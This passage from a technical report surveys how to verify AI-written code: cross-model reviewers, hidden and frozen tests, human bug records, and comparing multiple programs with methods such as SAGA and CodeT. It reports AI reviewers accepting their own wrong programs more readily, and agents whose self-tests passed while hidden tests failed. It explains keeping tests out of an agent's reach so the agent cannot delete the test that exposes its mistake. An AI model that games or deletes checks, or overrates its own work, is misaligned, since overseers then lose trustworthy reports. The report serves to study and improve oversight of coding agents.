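| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
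| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

No reviewer was good at telling wrong programs from correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected more wrong programs than any other model, but it rejected almost as many correct ones. If its two verdicts on a pair had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 25% of pairs. It did so in only 8.6%, which implies that it gave both programs the same verdict about five times in six, so its verdict apparently depended more on the request than on the program.

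The three GPT reviewers were far more lenient with their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong programs, but only 37% to 52% of other authors'. Each also rejected fewer of its own correct programs, 14% to 34% compared with 45% to 61% of other authors'. The difference is nearly as large for correct programs as for wrong ones, so the reviewers were only slightly worse, if at all, at telling correct programs from wrong ones when the code was their own. Their leniency is therefore a weaker argument for using a different model than the figures for wrong programs alone would suggest.

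The evidence of a blind spot is stronger for Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other authors'. It rejected so few correct programs from any author that general leniency towards its own code could explain only about nine percentage points of that gap. The rest may come from errors it is particularly bad at detecting. But Opus 5.5 was the best programmer of the ten models, so its mistakes may have been harder for any reviewer to find. Two other models, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5, accepted their own wrong programs 4 to 5 points more often than other authors', and the remaining four showed no clear difference.

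The experiment probably understates what a different model can do. Each author had solved the same request correctly on another attempt, so the sample leaves out the mistakes a model makes every time, where a different model should have the greatest advantage. The reviewers also saw the code, so they could copy its mistakes.

In the same study, test suites written from the specification alone often rejected correct code. Cuadron and Gupta asked four models for such suites, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of them. Each model's suites rejected 13% to 84% of that model's own wrong programs, but these figures come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. With so many false alarms, a rejection is weak evidence that a program is wrong.

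### Adding a second suite

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared adding tests from the same model with adding tests from a different one. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote tests for existing Python modules. A mutation-testing tool then planted small faults in the modules and listed those the tests missed. Either Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote more tests aimed at the missed faults, in up to four rounds. A new test counted only if it passed on the original module, and it caught a fault if it failed on the altered one, so the score did not depend on any model's judgement.

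In an early analysis, the different model, from OpenAI, caught 217 faults that Sonnet missed and Sonnet caught none that OpenAI's model missed, but most of this difference came from a limit of 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) on each of Sonnet's replies. Sonnet wrote much longer replies than OpenAI's model, and the experiment gave it no credit for those that were cut off. After Otterson corrected the limit and repeated or excluded the affected runs, the difference fell to five faults, all in one module. On three of the four modules that remained in the comparison, both models caught nearly everything.

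In that experiment, each arrangement started from a different first suite, and those suites varied widely in quality. Otterson therefore ran a second experiment in which both models continued from the same tests, with five starting suites for each of four modules. Sonnet caught an average of 78% of the faults that its first suite had missed. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 17.8 percentage points more, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 34.7 points.

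More than half of the extra faults came from a single run in which one of Sonnet's replies broke the required format and another exceeded the new limit of 32,000 tokens. Without that run, the advantage falls to 12.9 points. The clearest sign of a real difference in ability came from one module with numerical calculations, where Sonnet caught five of the ten remaining faults in every run, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught all ten in four runs out of five.

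So most of the gain came from returning to the faults that the first suite had missed, and changing the model added a smaller amount. The experiment measures cross-model testing only indirectly, because the tool had planted the faults and both models could see the code and each fault. It also lacked the reverse arrangement, with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the first suite and Sonnet the second, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra did better because it differs from Sonnet or because it is better at this task.

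Zhang and colleagues found that, on AtCoder problems, merging DeepSeek-V3's test inputs with another model's exposed all the known wrong programs for more problems than one model's inputs did. But people had written those programs, a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, and the merged suites were larger. The result supports using several models to find varied inputs, though it doesn't show that one model's expected values will be right where another's are wrong.

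### Choosing the tester

A second model helps only if its tests are usually right, and many model-written tests are not. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) compared the verdicts of generated tests with official results for 14,440 programs that Qwen3.6-35B had written, five at a time, for contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The generated tests gave the right verdict on 53% of the programs, compared with 93% for the few public tests supplied with the problems.

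About 72% of the programs were correct, so accepting all of them would have been right more often than following the generated tests. The tests were still somewhat informative. Their correlation with the official results was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance (the public tests scored 0.83). Together these figures imply that the generated tests approved about 41% of the correct programs and 15% of the wrong ones. Their main weakness was therefore that they rejected correct programs. In more than half the cases where a model produced tests, none of the five programs passed them.

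Hu then used the tests to choose one of the five programs, keeping the first if none passed. The share of problems solved rose from 72.3% to 75.0% with generated tests and to 80.5% with public ones. Choosing a correct program whenever there was one would have solved 84.1%. The generated tests turned 80 failures into successes and only 2 successes into failures. They were too unreliable to block a release but still useful for choosing among candidates, because rejecting a correct program does little harm if another correct one remains. The same was true of the tests for the controller programs that Chen and colleagues studied.

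How well a model programs is a poor guide to how well it tests. GPT-6 Astra completed more of Cuadron and Gupta's series of requests than seven of the other nine models, but as a reviewer it barely distinguished wrong programs from correct ones. In Hamdi and colleagues' study of engineering software, Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at programming but wrote much less reliable tests than Astra did. A team can compare candidate models directly by collecting tasks for which it has both a correct program and some wrong ones, then checking whether each model's tests accept the correct program and reject the wrong ones.

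Among testers of similar ability, a model from a different developer and with a different base model is the better choice. Both matter because models from different developers can share a base model. DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Hu, a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues found that models check solutions better when they are less similar to the model that produced the solutions. That study concerned checking solutions in general rather than writing code-blind tests.

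Using a model from a different family does not necessarily make up for lower ability. Hu also asked models to choose among the five programs by reading them. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the programs raised the share of problems solved by 3.5 points, while a smaller model from another family raised it by 2.0. Hu attributes the gap to the smaller model's lower ability. Since size and family changed together, we can't tell from this comparison whether the different family helped at all.

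Tests from a weaker model can still be worth adding to those from a stronger one. Suppose 100 faults remain in a set of programs and a suite from the author's model catches 50. A second suite from that model would also catch 50, but 40 would be the same, so the total would rise to 60. A suite from a weaker model catches only 30. If it catches faults independently of the first suite, 15 of them are new and the total rises to 65. The weaker model's suite is then a better addition than the second suite, even though it would be a poor replacement for the first. If the first suite had already caught 25 of those 30 faults, the total would be only 55 and the second suite from the stronger model would be the better addition.

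For programming, the evidence is closer to the less favourable case. Cuadron and Gupta found that weaker agents seldom completed requests that stronger ones had failed. It is unknown whether this also holds for testing. A team considering a weaker tester should count the faults that only this tester finds and weigh them against the extra false alarms, which take time to investigate.

Changing the model does not protect against a false statement in the instructions. In an experiment reported in *Verification Trap* (2026), models given a prompt with a false premise wrote tests with fewer unsorted lists, the inputs that could have exposed programs relying on that premise. This happened with models of different sizes and on two sets of problems. If the shop's specification said "more than 10" by mistake, a tester from any developer could correctly derive $200 for ten items from it. To catch the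 error, the tester needs information from outside the specification, such as the shop owner's answer or a receipt from an earlier order of ten.

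## Using tests and bug records from people

People can supply four kinds of information that don't depend on a model's reading of the specification: expected answers, tests that the model never sees, records of past bugs, and rulings on what the specification means. For example, a shop owner knows that a bill for ten items should total $190, not $200, even if every model has misread the pricing rule.

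### How each contribution enters a test suite

| What people supply | Example from the shop | How it enters the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | The owner works out that ten items at $20 cost $190 | A test with that order and that total, which no model may edit |
| Hidden tests | A colleague writes tests from the specification | Software outside the agent's reach runs them after each submission |
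| Past bugs | A customer who ordered ten items paid the full price | A test that repeats the order, fails on the faulty version and passes on the corrected one |
| Rulings | The owner decides that ten identical pens count as ten items | A new rule in the specification, and a test for it |

Working out expected results by hand is slow, so people should do it where interpretations of the specification are most likely to differ, such as at boundaries and for any input where two testers expect different results.

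Hidden tests, like frozen ones, must stay out of the agent's reach. Cuadron and Gupta ran theirs in an isolated container that received only the agent's saved code. Their software restored the original test files before every run and counted a skipped or deleted test as a failure.

A test for a past bug has to run on both the faulty and the corrected versions of the program. If it passes on the faulty version, it does not detect the bug. If it fails on the corrected version, either the expected value or the correction is wrong.

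Tests written by people also go out of date. In the project histories that Cuadron and Gupta used, by the end of a series of twenty changes, 24.5% of the earlier tests checked behaviour that developers had since replaced. Somebody with authority over the specification has to retire such tests, because an agent allowed to delete old tests could also delete the one that exposes its mistake.

### Wrong programs as a guide to test inputs

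Past mistakes can also help a model choose inputs for new tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Its dataset, TCGBench, contains 1,840 problems from the contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. Each problem comes with an average of about 37 failed submissions from people, which either gave a wrong answer or ran out of time.

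Test suites were scored in two ways. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong programs that a suite rejects. *Verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program. A suite that rejects 36 of a problem's 37 wrong programs has a detection rate of 97% on that problem but adds nothing to verifier accuracy. Neither measure counts correct programs that a suite wrongly rejects.

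In *direct generation*, a model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models each wrote 50 tests per problem this way, and a comparison with a correct program showed that many were invalid. The detection rate was often below 60%, and verifier accuracy was generally below 10%.

Ma and colleagues' own method, SAGA, uses people's submissions to guide the model:

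1. The model reads the problem and ten correct programs by different people. It looks for the special cases that their authors guarded against and states them as constraints on the input.
2. The model compares a person's wrong submission with the same person's later correct one, and looks for inputs on which the two behave differently.
3. The model writes scripts that generate such inputs, with checks that each input obeys the problem's limits.
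4. A correct program runs on the inputs and supplies the expected outputs.

The main comparison used a smaller set of 270 recent problems, with about 41 wrong submissions each. Every method in this table used DeepSeek-V3 and up to 50 tests per problem:

| Method | Source of the inputs | Source of the expected outputs | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestChain (direct generation) | Model | Model | 68.31% | 11.88% |
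| Random inputs | Random generation | Correct program | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA, correct submissions only | Model guided by people's correct programs | Correct program | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| SAGA, corrected mistakes only | Model guided by wrong programs and their corrections | Correct program | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| SAGA in full | Model guided by both | Correct program | 90.62% | 32.58% |

SAGA beat direct generation by 22 percentage points on detection and 21 on verifier accuracy, but not all of that gain came from people's submissions. Random inputs, with a correct program to supply the outputs, raised detection by 13 points and verifier accuracy by 5. SAGA added another 9 and 16 points, respectively. People's submissions therefore helped most with the last few faults, which random inputs rarely trigger.

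Even SAGA missed at least one wrong program on two-thirds of the problems. If each wrong program had an independent 9.4% chance of going undetected, SAGA would have caught all 41 on only about 2% of problems. It caught them all on a third, so its misses must have been concentrated in certain problems.

Extra correct submissions don't seem to make up for the loss of wrong ones. When Ma and colleagues removed the comparison of wrong and corrected programs and doubled the number of correct submissions, verifier accuracy on the full dataset's Codeforces problems fell from 47.08% to 38.73%. This result may overstate the value of wrong submissions, because the ones that guide SAGA appear to come from the same pool as the ones used to score it. The version guided only by correct submissions doesn't have this problem, and it still beat random inputs by 9 points on verifier accuracy.

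SAGA needs a correct program, so it helps with finding inputs but does not solve the oracle problem. A team replacing an old system may use that system as the reference where its behaviour should stay the same. A team writing something new can still take inputs from past mistakes, but somebody has to work out the correct outputs. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current model would probably write better tests without this help.

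### Whether people's mistakes differ from models' mistakes

Bug records from people are useful partly because people and models tend to make different mistakes. Ma and colleagues used principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few dimensions, to plot the errors in programs written by both. The models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were widely spread. Test suites built mainly from model-generated material also missed far more faults in human programs than in model-written ones.

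The plot shows a contrast but does not measure its size, and part of the contrast may arise because there were many human authors and only a few models. Submissions from many people would vary more than programs from a few models even if no one person's programs varied more than one model's. Still, the clustering is consistent with the experiments in which agents from different companies confused the circumcircle with the smallest enclosing circle.

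Human bugs can be relevant even to a team that tests only AI-written code. Ma and colleagues also took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. LiveCodeBench's expected outputs come from correct programs, but its inputs come from a model, so its tests probably lacked inputs that trigger the faults.

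### Why more tests of the same kind stop helping

Ma and colleagues also explain why a team can't always make up for weak tests by generating more of them. Suppose each test has a chance p of exposing a fault. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of n tests exposes it would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows.

Tests from one source tend to expose the same faults and miss the same faults. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tests, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The number of tests that expose the fault then has a variance of

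np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance for independent tests. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they question several members of one household, whose answers resemble each other, and they divide the sample size by this factor. The effective number of tests is therefore

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, even a million tests are worth only about ten independent ones. Putting 1/ρ in place of n in the first formula gives the limit on detection:

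1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

The table shows the result when a single test has a 10% chance of exposing the fault:

| Number of tests | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 43% |
| 50 | 99% | 78% | 59% |
| 500 | 100% | 87% | 64% |
| Limit | 100% | 88% | 65% |

The limit is approximate because n_eff reproduces the variance but not the chance that every test misses. Suppose a tester's inputs can never reach 47% of faults, and each test has a 19% chance of exposing any other fault. Then p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, as in the last column, but detection stops at 53% instead of 65%. If every fault had at least a small chance of exposure, detection would eventually reach 100%, though perhaps very slowly.

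These objections don't change the practical advice that, once returns diminish, a new source of tests is more useful than another batch from the old one. On the AtCoder problems, random inputs detected 82.9% of wrong programs with 100 tests, while SAGA detected 93.8% with 50. Mixing random inputs from two models also helped. On the Codeforces problems, verifier accuracy averaged over suites of up to 50 tests was 0.20 with inputs from DeepSeek-V3, 0.17 with inputs from Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.26 with a mixture. A correct program supplied the outputs, as with Zhang and colleagues' merged suites, so the gain came from the inputs alone.

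### Expert testers and models in 2025

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with people. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 and 200 wrong human submissions for each, 100,000 in all. In one task, the tester read a wrong program and had to find a single input that exposed its fault. In the other, the tester saw only the problem and wrote a set of inputs to expose as many of the wrong programs as possible.

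Experts succeeded in 93.3% of cases on the first task, while the best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, succeeded in 43.8%. On the second task the gap almost disappeared as the number of inputs grew:

| Inputs per problem | Experts | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 50.8% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 74.1% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 95.7% | 80.0% |

The human figures come from two experienced contestants working on 20 problems, so they are weak evidence about people in general. The models tested were also far weaker than current ones. The study is now mainly useful for showing where people had the advantage, which was in reading a particular program and working out how to break it. A good model could already write a broad set of inputs nearly as well as people could. Neither task required the tester to know the right output.

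Tests written by people also overlap in which wrong programs they expose. The experts' five inputs exposed 85.7% of the wrong programs, whereas five independent inputs as strong as the experts' first would have exposed 98%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures are 82.3% and 97%. In both cases, the five inputs exposed about as many wrong programs as 2.4 independent ones would have. Fitting Ma and colleagues' formula to these results gives upper limits of about 95% for the experts and 93% for the model, but both exceeded their limits with 20 inputs. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how soon extra inputs add less than for estimating the maximum share of wrong programs they can expose.

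### What developers' hidden tests caught

Unlike a contest problem, most software grows through a series of changes, and later work builds on any undetected mistake. Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, to measure this, and arranged its requests in 280 chains of 20. For each request, they found a stretch of a project's history in which the developers had changed both the program and its tests, and kept it only if the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. A model wrote the request from those tests without seeing the developers' code, and three models had to accept the wording.

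Ten agents then worked through the chains. Each agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. After each submission, the hidden tests for all requests so far ran on the code, but the agent never learned the results.

When they started from correct code, the agents completed about 95% of requests. If 5% of requests failed independently, 36% of chains would have no errors, and the agents completed about 39% without an error. They finished 51% of chains with all the hidden tests passing, because they sometimes repaired an earlier error.

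Agents were also more likely to fail the next request after an unnoticed error, partly because errors tend to occur where the work is hard. To allow for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave three of the agents the same next requests, starting from the developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of these requests when it continued from its own unnoticed error and 5.6% when it started from the correct code. The rates were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Claude Fable 5, though chance could explain Claude Fable 5's difference.

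The agents' own tests gave little protection. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. When the agents reviewed finished code, only 53% of their verdicts were right, barely better than guessing, so these reviews could not replace the hidden tests either.

The suites that four models wrote from the specification alone, many of which rejected correct code, had a further problem:

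| Model | Suites that accepted the correct human program | Suites that rejected the model's own wrong programs | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% | 10 |

A rejection is evidence of a fault only if a suite rejects wrong programs more often than correct ones. GLM-5.2's suites did, but Fable 5's suites rejected 13% of its own wrong programs, while 44% of them failed to accept the human-written program. GPT-5.6's results showed the same reversal. This may be chance, because the two columns cover different sets of projects and the numbers in the last column are small. It could also happen because a model makes the same choice in its tests and its program where the specification leaves a detail open, while the developers chose differently.

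### How much one outside message helps

Cuadron and Gupta then used the hidden tests to simulate a user who reports only that the software doesn't work. After each failed request except the last in a chain, the agent received the specification again, with a message that outside verification had failed, and had one round to repair the code. On average, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten agents it could have been due to chance.

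The agents repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request without a message, and between 28% and 60% with one. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working feature broke at some stage, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent doing the repair had no memory of writing the code and could break something else while fixing it.

A more informative message worked better. In a separate experiment, two agents continued the conversation in which they had made the error, and Cuadron and Gupta varied what the agents heard:

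| Message | Errors GPT-5.6 repaired | Errors Kimi K3 repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30% | 29% |
| Names of the failing tests, once | 46% | 47% |
| "Verification failed", up to four times | 48% | 53% |
| "Verification failed", up to eight times | 54% | 59% |

One round of feedback that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds that only rejected the code. Similarly, a user who reports that an order of ten items came to $200 helps more than one who reports only that the total is wrong. If the tests are hidden, a team has to weigh the benefit of naming them against the need to keep them secret.

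The person who reports problems does not have to be right every time. When Cuadron and Gupta also rejected one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit.

### Requests that every agent failed

Every agent failed the same 44 of the 280 chains on its first attempt. If the agents had failed independently at their own rates, there would have been about 0.2 such chains. When two agents both failed somewhere in a chain, their first errors fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4%. Each agent made eight attempts at every chain, and all 80 attempts failed on 19 chains.

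These figures, like the count of 114 benchmark tasks that all six models failed, overstate how often the agents made the same mistake, partly because some of the hidden tests may be unfair. A model that reran doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to tests that it judged to be stricter than the specification or to contradict it, but no person has checked those judgements. Cuadron and Gupta had already removed 14 chains in which a hidden test depended on how the developers had written an earlier part of the program. Even a test from the original developers can therefore require something that the specification doesn't.

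One case they describe does look like a shared mistake. It comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. The eighth request in the chain introduced three decorators (markers that a programmer places above a function), each of which had to work alone. The ninth required all three to work together on one function and did not mention using them alone. GPT-5.6 wrote that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and changed two of them so that they no longer worked alone. Its tests covered only the combined use, and they passed.

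GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 then failed the same two hidden tests from the eighth request, while the other five agents passed. A second model writing tests from the ninth request might well have missed the problem too, since that request gives no reason to test a decorator alone. The older tests caught it because they checked for behaviour the developers had wanted earlier.

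In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new request's tests all passed and only earlier behaviour broke. A team that tested each change only against that change's specification would have accepted all of these changes.

### Model-written tests for known bugs

One result seems to favour tests written by models over tests written by people. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 29 bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of past faults in open-source Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one test function for each bug. A test counted as a success if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. The model's tests succeeded for 20 bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests succeeded for 5 (17.2%).

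The model could use a description of each bug and the developers' line-by-line fix, while the people had written their tests before the bug was found or without regard to it. The choice of bugs also puts the human tests at a disadvantage. A bug that a project's tests catch immediately rarely enters such a collection, so the sample consists largely of bugs that those tests had already missed.

A fair comparison would give people the same bug reports and corrections as the model, or withhold them from both. Vathana and colleagues included eight functions for which a researcher and the model had equal information, but their fault-detection figures cover only the 29 bugs. They recommend keeping human-written test suites and using models to add tests when a bug has just been fixed.

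Read this way, the study supports using bug records from people. A person had noticed each fault, described it and decided what the program should do instead, and the model turned that record into a test. Seeing the correction helps a tester because the tester can copy it, and seeing faulty code harms a tester for the same reason.

The study gives another example of how little coverage reveals. On a wider set of 52 tasks, the model's tests ran 88.5% of the lines and the human tests ran 84.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

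The model still failed on nine of the 29 bugs even with the correction available, so a team should run every such test on both versions before keeping it. Passing that check doesn't settle what the program should do. For a function that reads subtitle times, the model added inputs such as ".5s", which the existing program could not read. Whether the function should accept them depends on the rules of the subtitle format and is for the project's maintainers to decide.

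## Comparing several programs written for the same task

A team can also test without expected answers by obtaining several programs for the same task, running them on the same inputs and investigating any input on which their outputs differ. If one program charges $200 for ten items and another charges $190, the team knows that something is wrong before anyone calculates the correct total. Majority voting would hide this disagreement instead of flagging it for investigation.

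### Running the comparison

1. Give every program the same interface, so that one set of inputs works for all of them.
2. Have the models write the programs in separate sessions, so that none can copy another.
3. Generate inputs that the specification allows.
4. Run every program on every input with a time limit, and record crashes and timeouts as outputs.
5. Compare the outputs. For any difference, find the smallest input that produces it and check the specification.

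Purely random inputs can easily miss a boundary. If the quantity is a random number from 1 to 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 orders to have a 95% chance of including one for exactly ten items. *Fuzzing* starts from sample inputs and changes them slightly, for example by adding one to an order for nine items to get an order for ten. A tool can also search directly for inputs on which two programs behave differently. Mahmud, Duan and colleagues (2025) used the property-based testing tool CrossHair for this in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*.

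Checking whether outputs are identical works only if each input has one correct output in one form. Two correct programs may list the same customers in different orders, so the team should sort any lists whose order doesn't matter before comparing them. The comparison should also allow for rounding, because if a correct answer may be a cent too high or too low, two correct answers can differ by two cents. When several answers are valid, as in finding a shortest route, the team can check that each route is possible and then compare only the lengths.

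Correct programs can also differ on an input that the specification doesn't cover. The requirement's owner then has to decide what should happen.

### Paraphrasing the request

Comparing programs can reveal a mistake only if they don't all make it. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, Wang and Zhu (2024) tried to obtain such programs by rewording the prompt. Their method applies a metamorphic relation to the prompt, namely that prompts with the same meaning should produce programs with the same behaviour.

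GPT-4 wrote a program from the original request. It then paraphrased the request's description, leaving the function's interface and examples unchanged, and wrote a program from each paraphrase. A fuzzer generated 20 inputs, and the method flagged the original program if more than half of the paraphrase programs gave a different output from it on at least one input.

GPT-4's original programs were wrong for 24 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The table shows how many programs each version of the method flagged:

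| Version | Wrong programs flagged, of 24 | Correct programs flagged, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrases | 14 | 9 |
| Five paraphrases | 18 | 12 |
| Seven paraphrases | 18 | 16 |
| Original request repeated five times | 13 or 14 | 10 |
| Five paraphrases, any difference counts | 18 or 20 | 31 |

In two rows, the published percentages imply different counts. With five paraphrases, the method caught 75% of the wrong programs and raised false alarms on 8.6% of the correct ones. Of the 134 programs it did not flag, 95.5% were correct, compared with 85.4% of all programs. But most of this benefit came from generating more programs. Rewording the request caught only four or five more of the 24 wrong programs than repeating it did, a small difference in a sample of that size.

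The method missed faults when the paraphrases were nearly identical. One task was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The paraphrases barely changed the wording, and all the programs made the same mistake.

False alarms arose when the paraphrases changed the meaning of the request. A request to remove all elements that occur more than once became a request to remove duplicates, which a model can read as keeping one copy of each. The programs written from the paraphrases then outvoted a correct program written from the original request.

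Later work gives little reason to expect that rewording requests will help much. *Code Roulette* (2025) added typos, synonyms and paraphrases to requests for four models. Typos quickly changed the structure of the resulting code, while synonyms and paraphrases changed it much less. The experiment measured how similar the code looked, so it doesn't show whether typos produce different mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that prompt style hardly affects shared failures, which suggests that changing the model is a better way to vary them.

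### What disagreement proves

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, showed how disagreement between a model's programs sets a minimum for its error rate. Let E be the chance that a program the model writes for a given task returns a wrong output on a random input. Let I, which they call the model's *incoherence* on the task, be the chance that two such programs, sampled independently, return different outputs on the same random input.

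If each input has only one correct output, two different outputs can't both be correct. Whenever the programs differ, therefore, at least one is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so

I ≤ E + E = 2E

The error rate is therefore at least half the incoherence. If two programs differ on 12% of inputs on average, the model's programs are wrong on at least 6%. By the same argument, the chance that programs from two different models differ is at most the sum of the two models' error rates.

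Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, however. Suppose that a share w of a model's programs apply the discount only above ten items and the rest are correct. On an order for ten, two programs differ if exactly one of them has the mistake, which happens with probability 2w(1 − w):

| Programs with the mistake | Chance that two programs differ | Minimum error rate implied |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
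| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, every program charges $200, so the error rate on this order is 1 and the incoherence is 0. The inequality still holds, but the team learns nothing from it, and generating more programs from the same model would not help. Even when the programs disagree, the team can't tell from the amount of disagreement which side is right. Disagreement of 18% could mean that one program in ten has the mistake or that nine in ten do.

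### How often comparison catches wrong programs

To test how well comparison works, Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and ran them on about 1,000 fuzzed inputs. Averaged over the models, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where the team found wrong outputs.

They report no false alarms, but this follows from how they defined an error. They counted any output that differed from the reference program's output as wrong, so when two programs' outputs differed, at least one was always an error. In ordinary use, a task with several valid answers can still produce false alarms.

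The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the HumanEval results for six of them:

| Model | Wrong outputs, all tasks | Faulty tasks on which programs disagreed | Wrong outputs where no disagreement appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 72% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
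| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |

Agreement among DeepSeek-R1's programs was a good sign that they were correct, since the error rate fell from 7.2% to 1.8% on tasks where they did not disagree. Claude 4 Opus was about equally accurate, but agreement among its programs indicated almost nothing because they tended to repeat one another's mistakes. These models date from 2025, and a team using a current one would have to measure how well agreement predicts correctness on tasks with known answers.

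In further tests with GPT-4o, adding programs revealed more faulty tasks than adding inputs did. Disagreement between two programs revealed 33% to 40% of the faulty tasks, while disagreement among ten revealed about 70% and among fifty just over 80%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 added only about six percentage points.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model's output more random, increased the detection rate from about 55% to between 76% and 81%. Part of that gain may come from occasional errors that a higher temperature can add, which are easy to detect because other programs don't share them. The detection rate could therefore rise without exposing any more shared mistakes.

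### Cross-checking programs against tests

A model can also write a pool of tests along with the pool of programs, and the team can use both to choose a program. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks a program from the group with the highest score.

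Suppose two programs pass the same three tests and a third program passes four. Counting passes would favour the third. CodeT multiplies the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, so it favours the pair, which scores 6 against 4. The reasoning is that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones usually go wrong in different ways.

One HumanEval task asks for a program that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 that wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. Ranking the groups by tests passed would have put the wrong one first. CodeT multiplies the number of programs by the number of tests passed, so it ranked the correct group first, with a score of 13,298 against 6,780.

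On another task, the same rule chose programs that shared a misreading. The task was to sort a list in a direction that depended on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs added up the whole list instead, and each passed 138 tests. Three programs correctly added only the two values, and each passed 158. CodeT chose the wrong group because it scored 552 (4 × 138) against 474 (3 × 158). Ranking the groups only by the number of tests each program passed would have chosen the right one.

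CodeT was a large improvement for the models of 2022. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a program picked at random was correct on 47.0% of HumanEval tasks. Picking from the largest group of programs with identical outputs raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT raised it to 65.8%. The tests therefore added information that the programs' agreement lacked, even though the same model wrote the tests and the programs. With a weaker model, code-cushman-001, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 of the 164 tasks although a correct program was available. After reading these cases, Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 80% of them to the model's failure to understand the task.

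*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared CodeT with simple pass counts on the same programs and tests, drawing 50 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes. On MBPP+, CodeT solved 6.1 percentage points more tasks than pass counting for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and about 3.5 points more for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. For the two largest models, the gain was about one point and could have been due to chance. On HumanEval+ there was no clear difference for any model, and on LiveCodeBench pass counting sometimes did better.

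Galanti and colleagues then generated up to 500 programs per task with the 7-billion-parameter model to find out where CodeT goes wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by CodeT, by an ideal rule that makes the best possible use of the test results, and by someone who could recognise any correct program:

| Benchmark | CodeT | Best choice from the test results | At least one correct program |
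|---|---|---|---|
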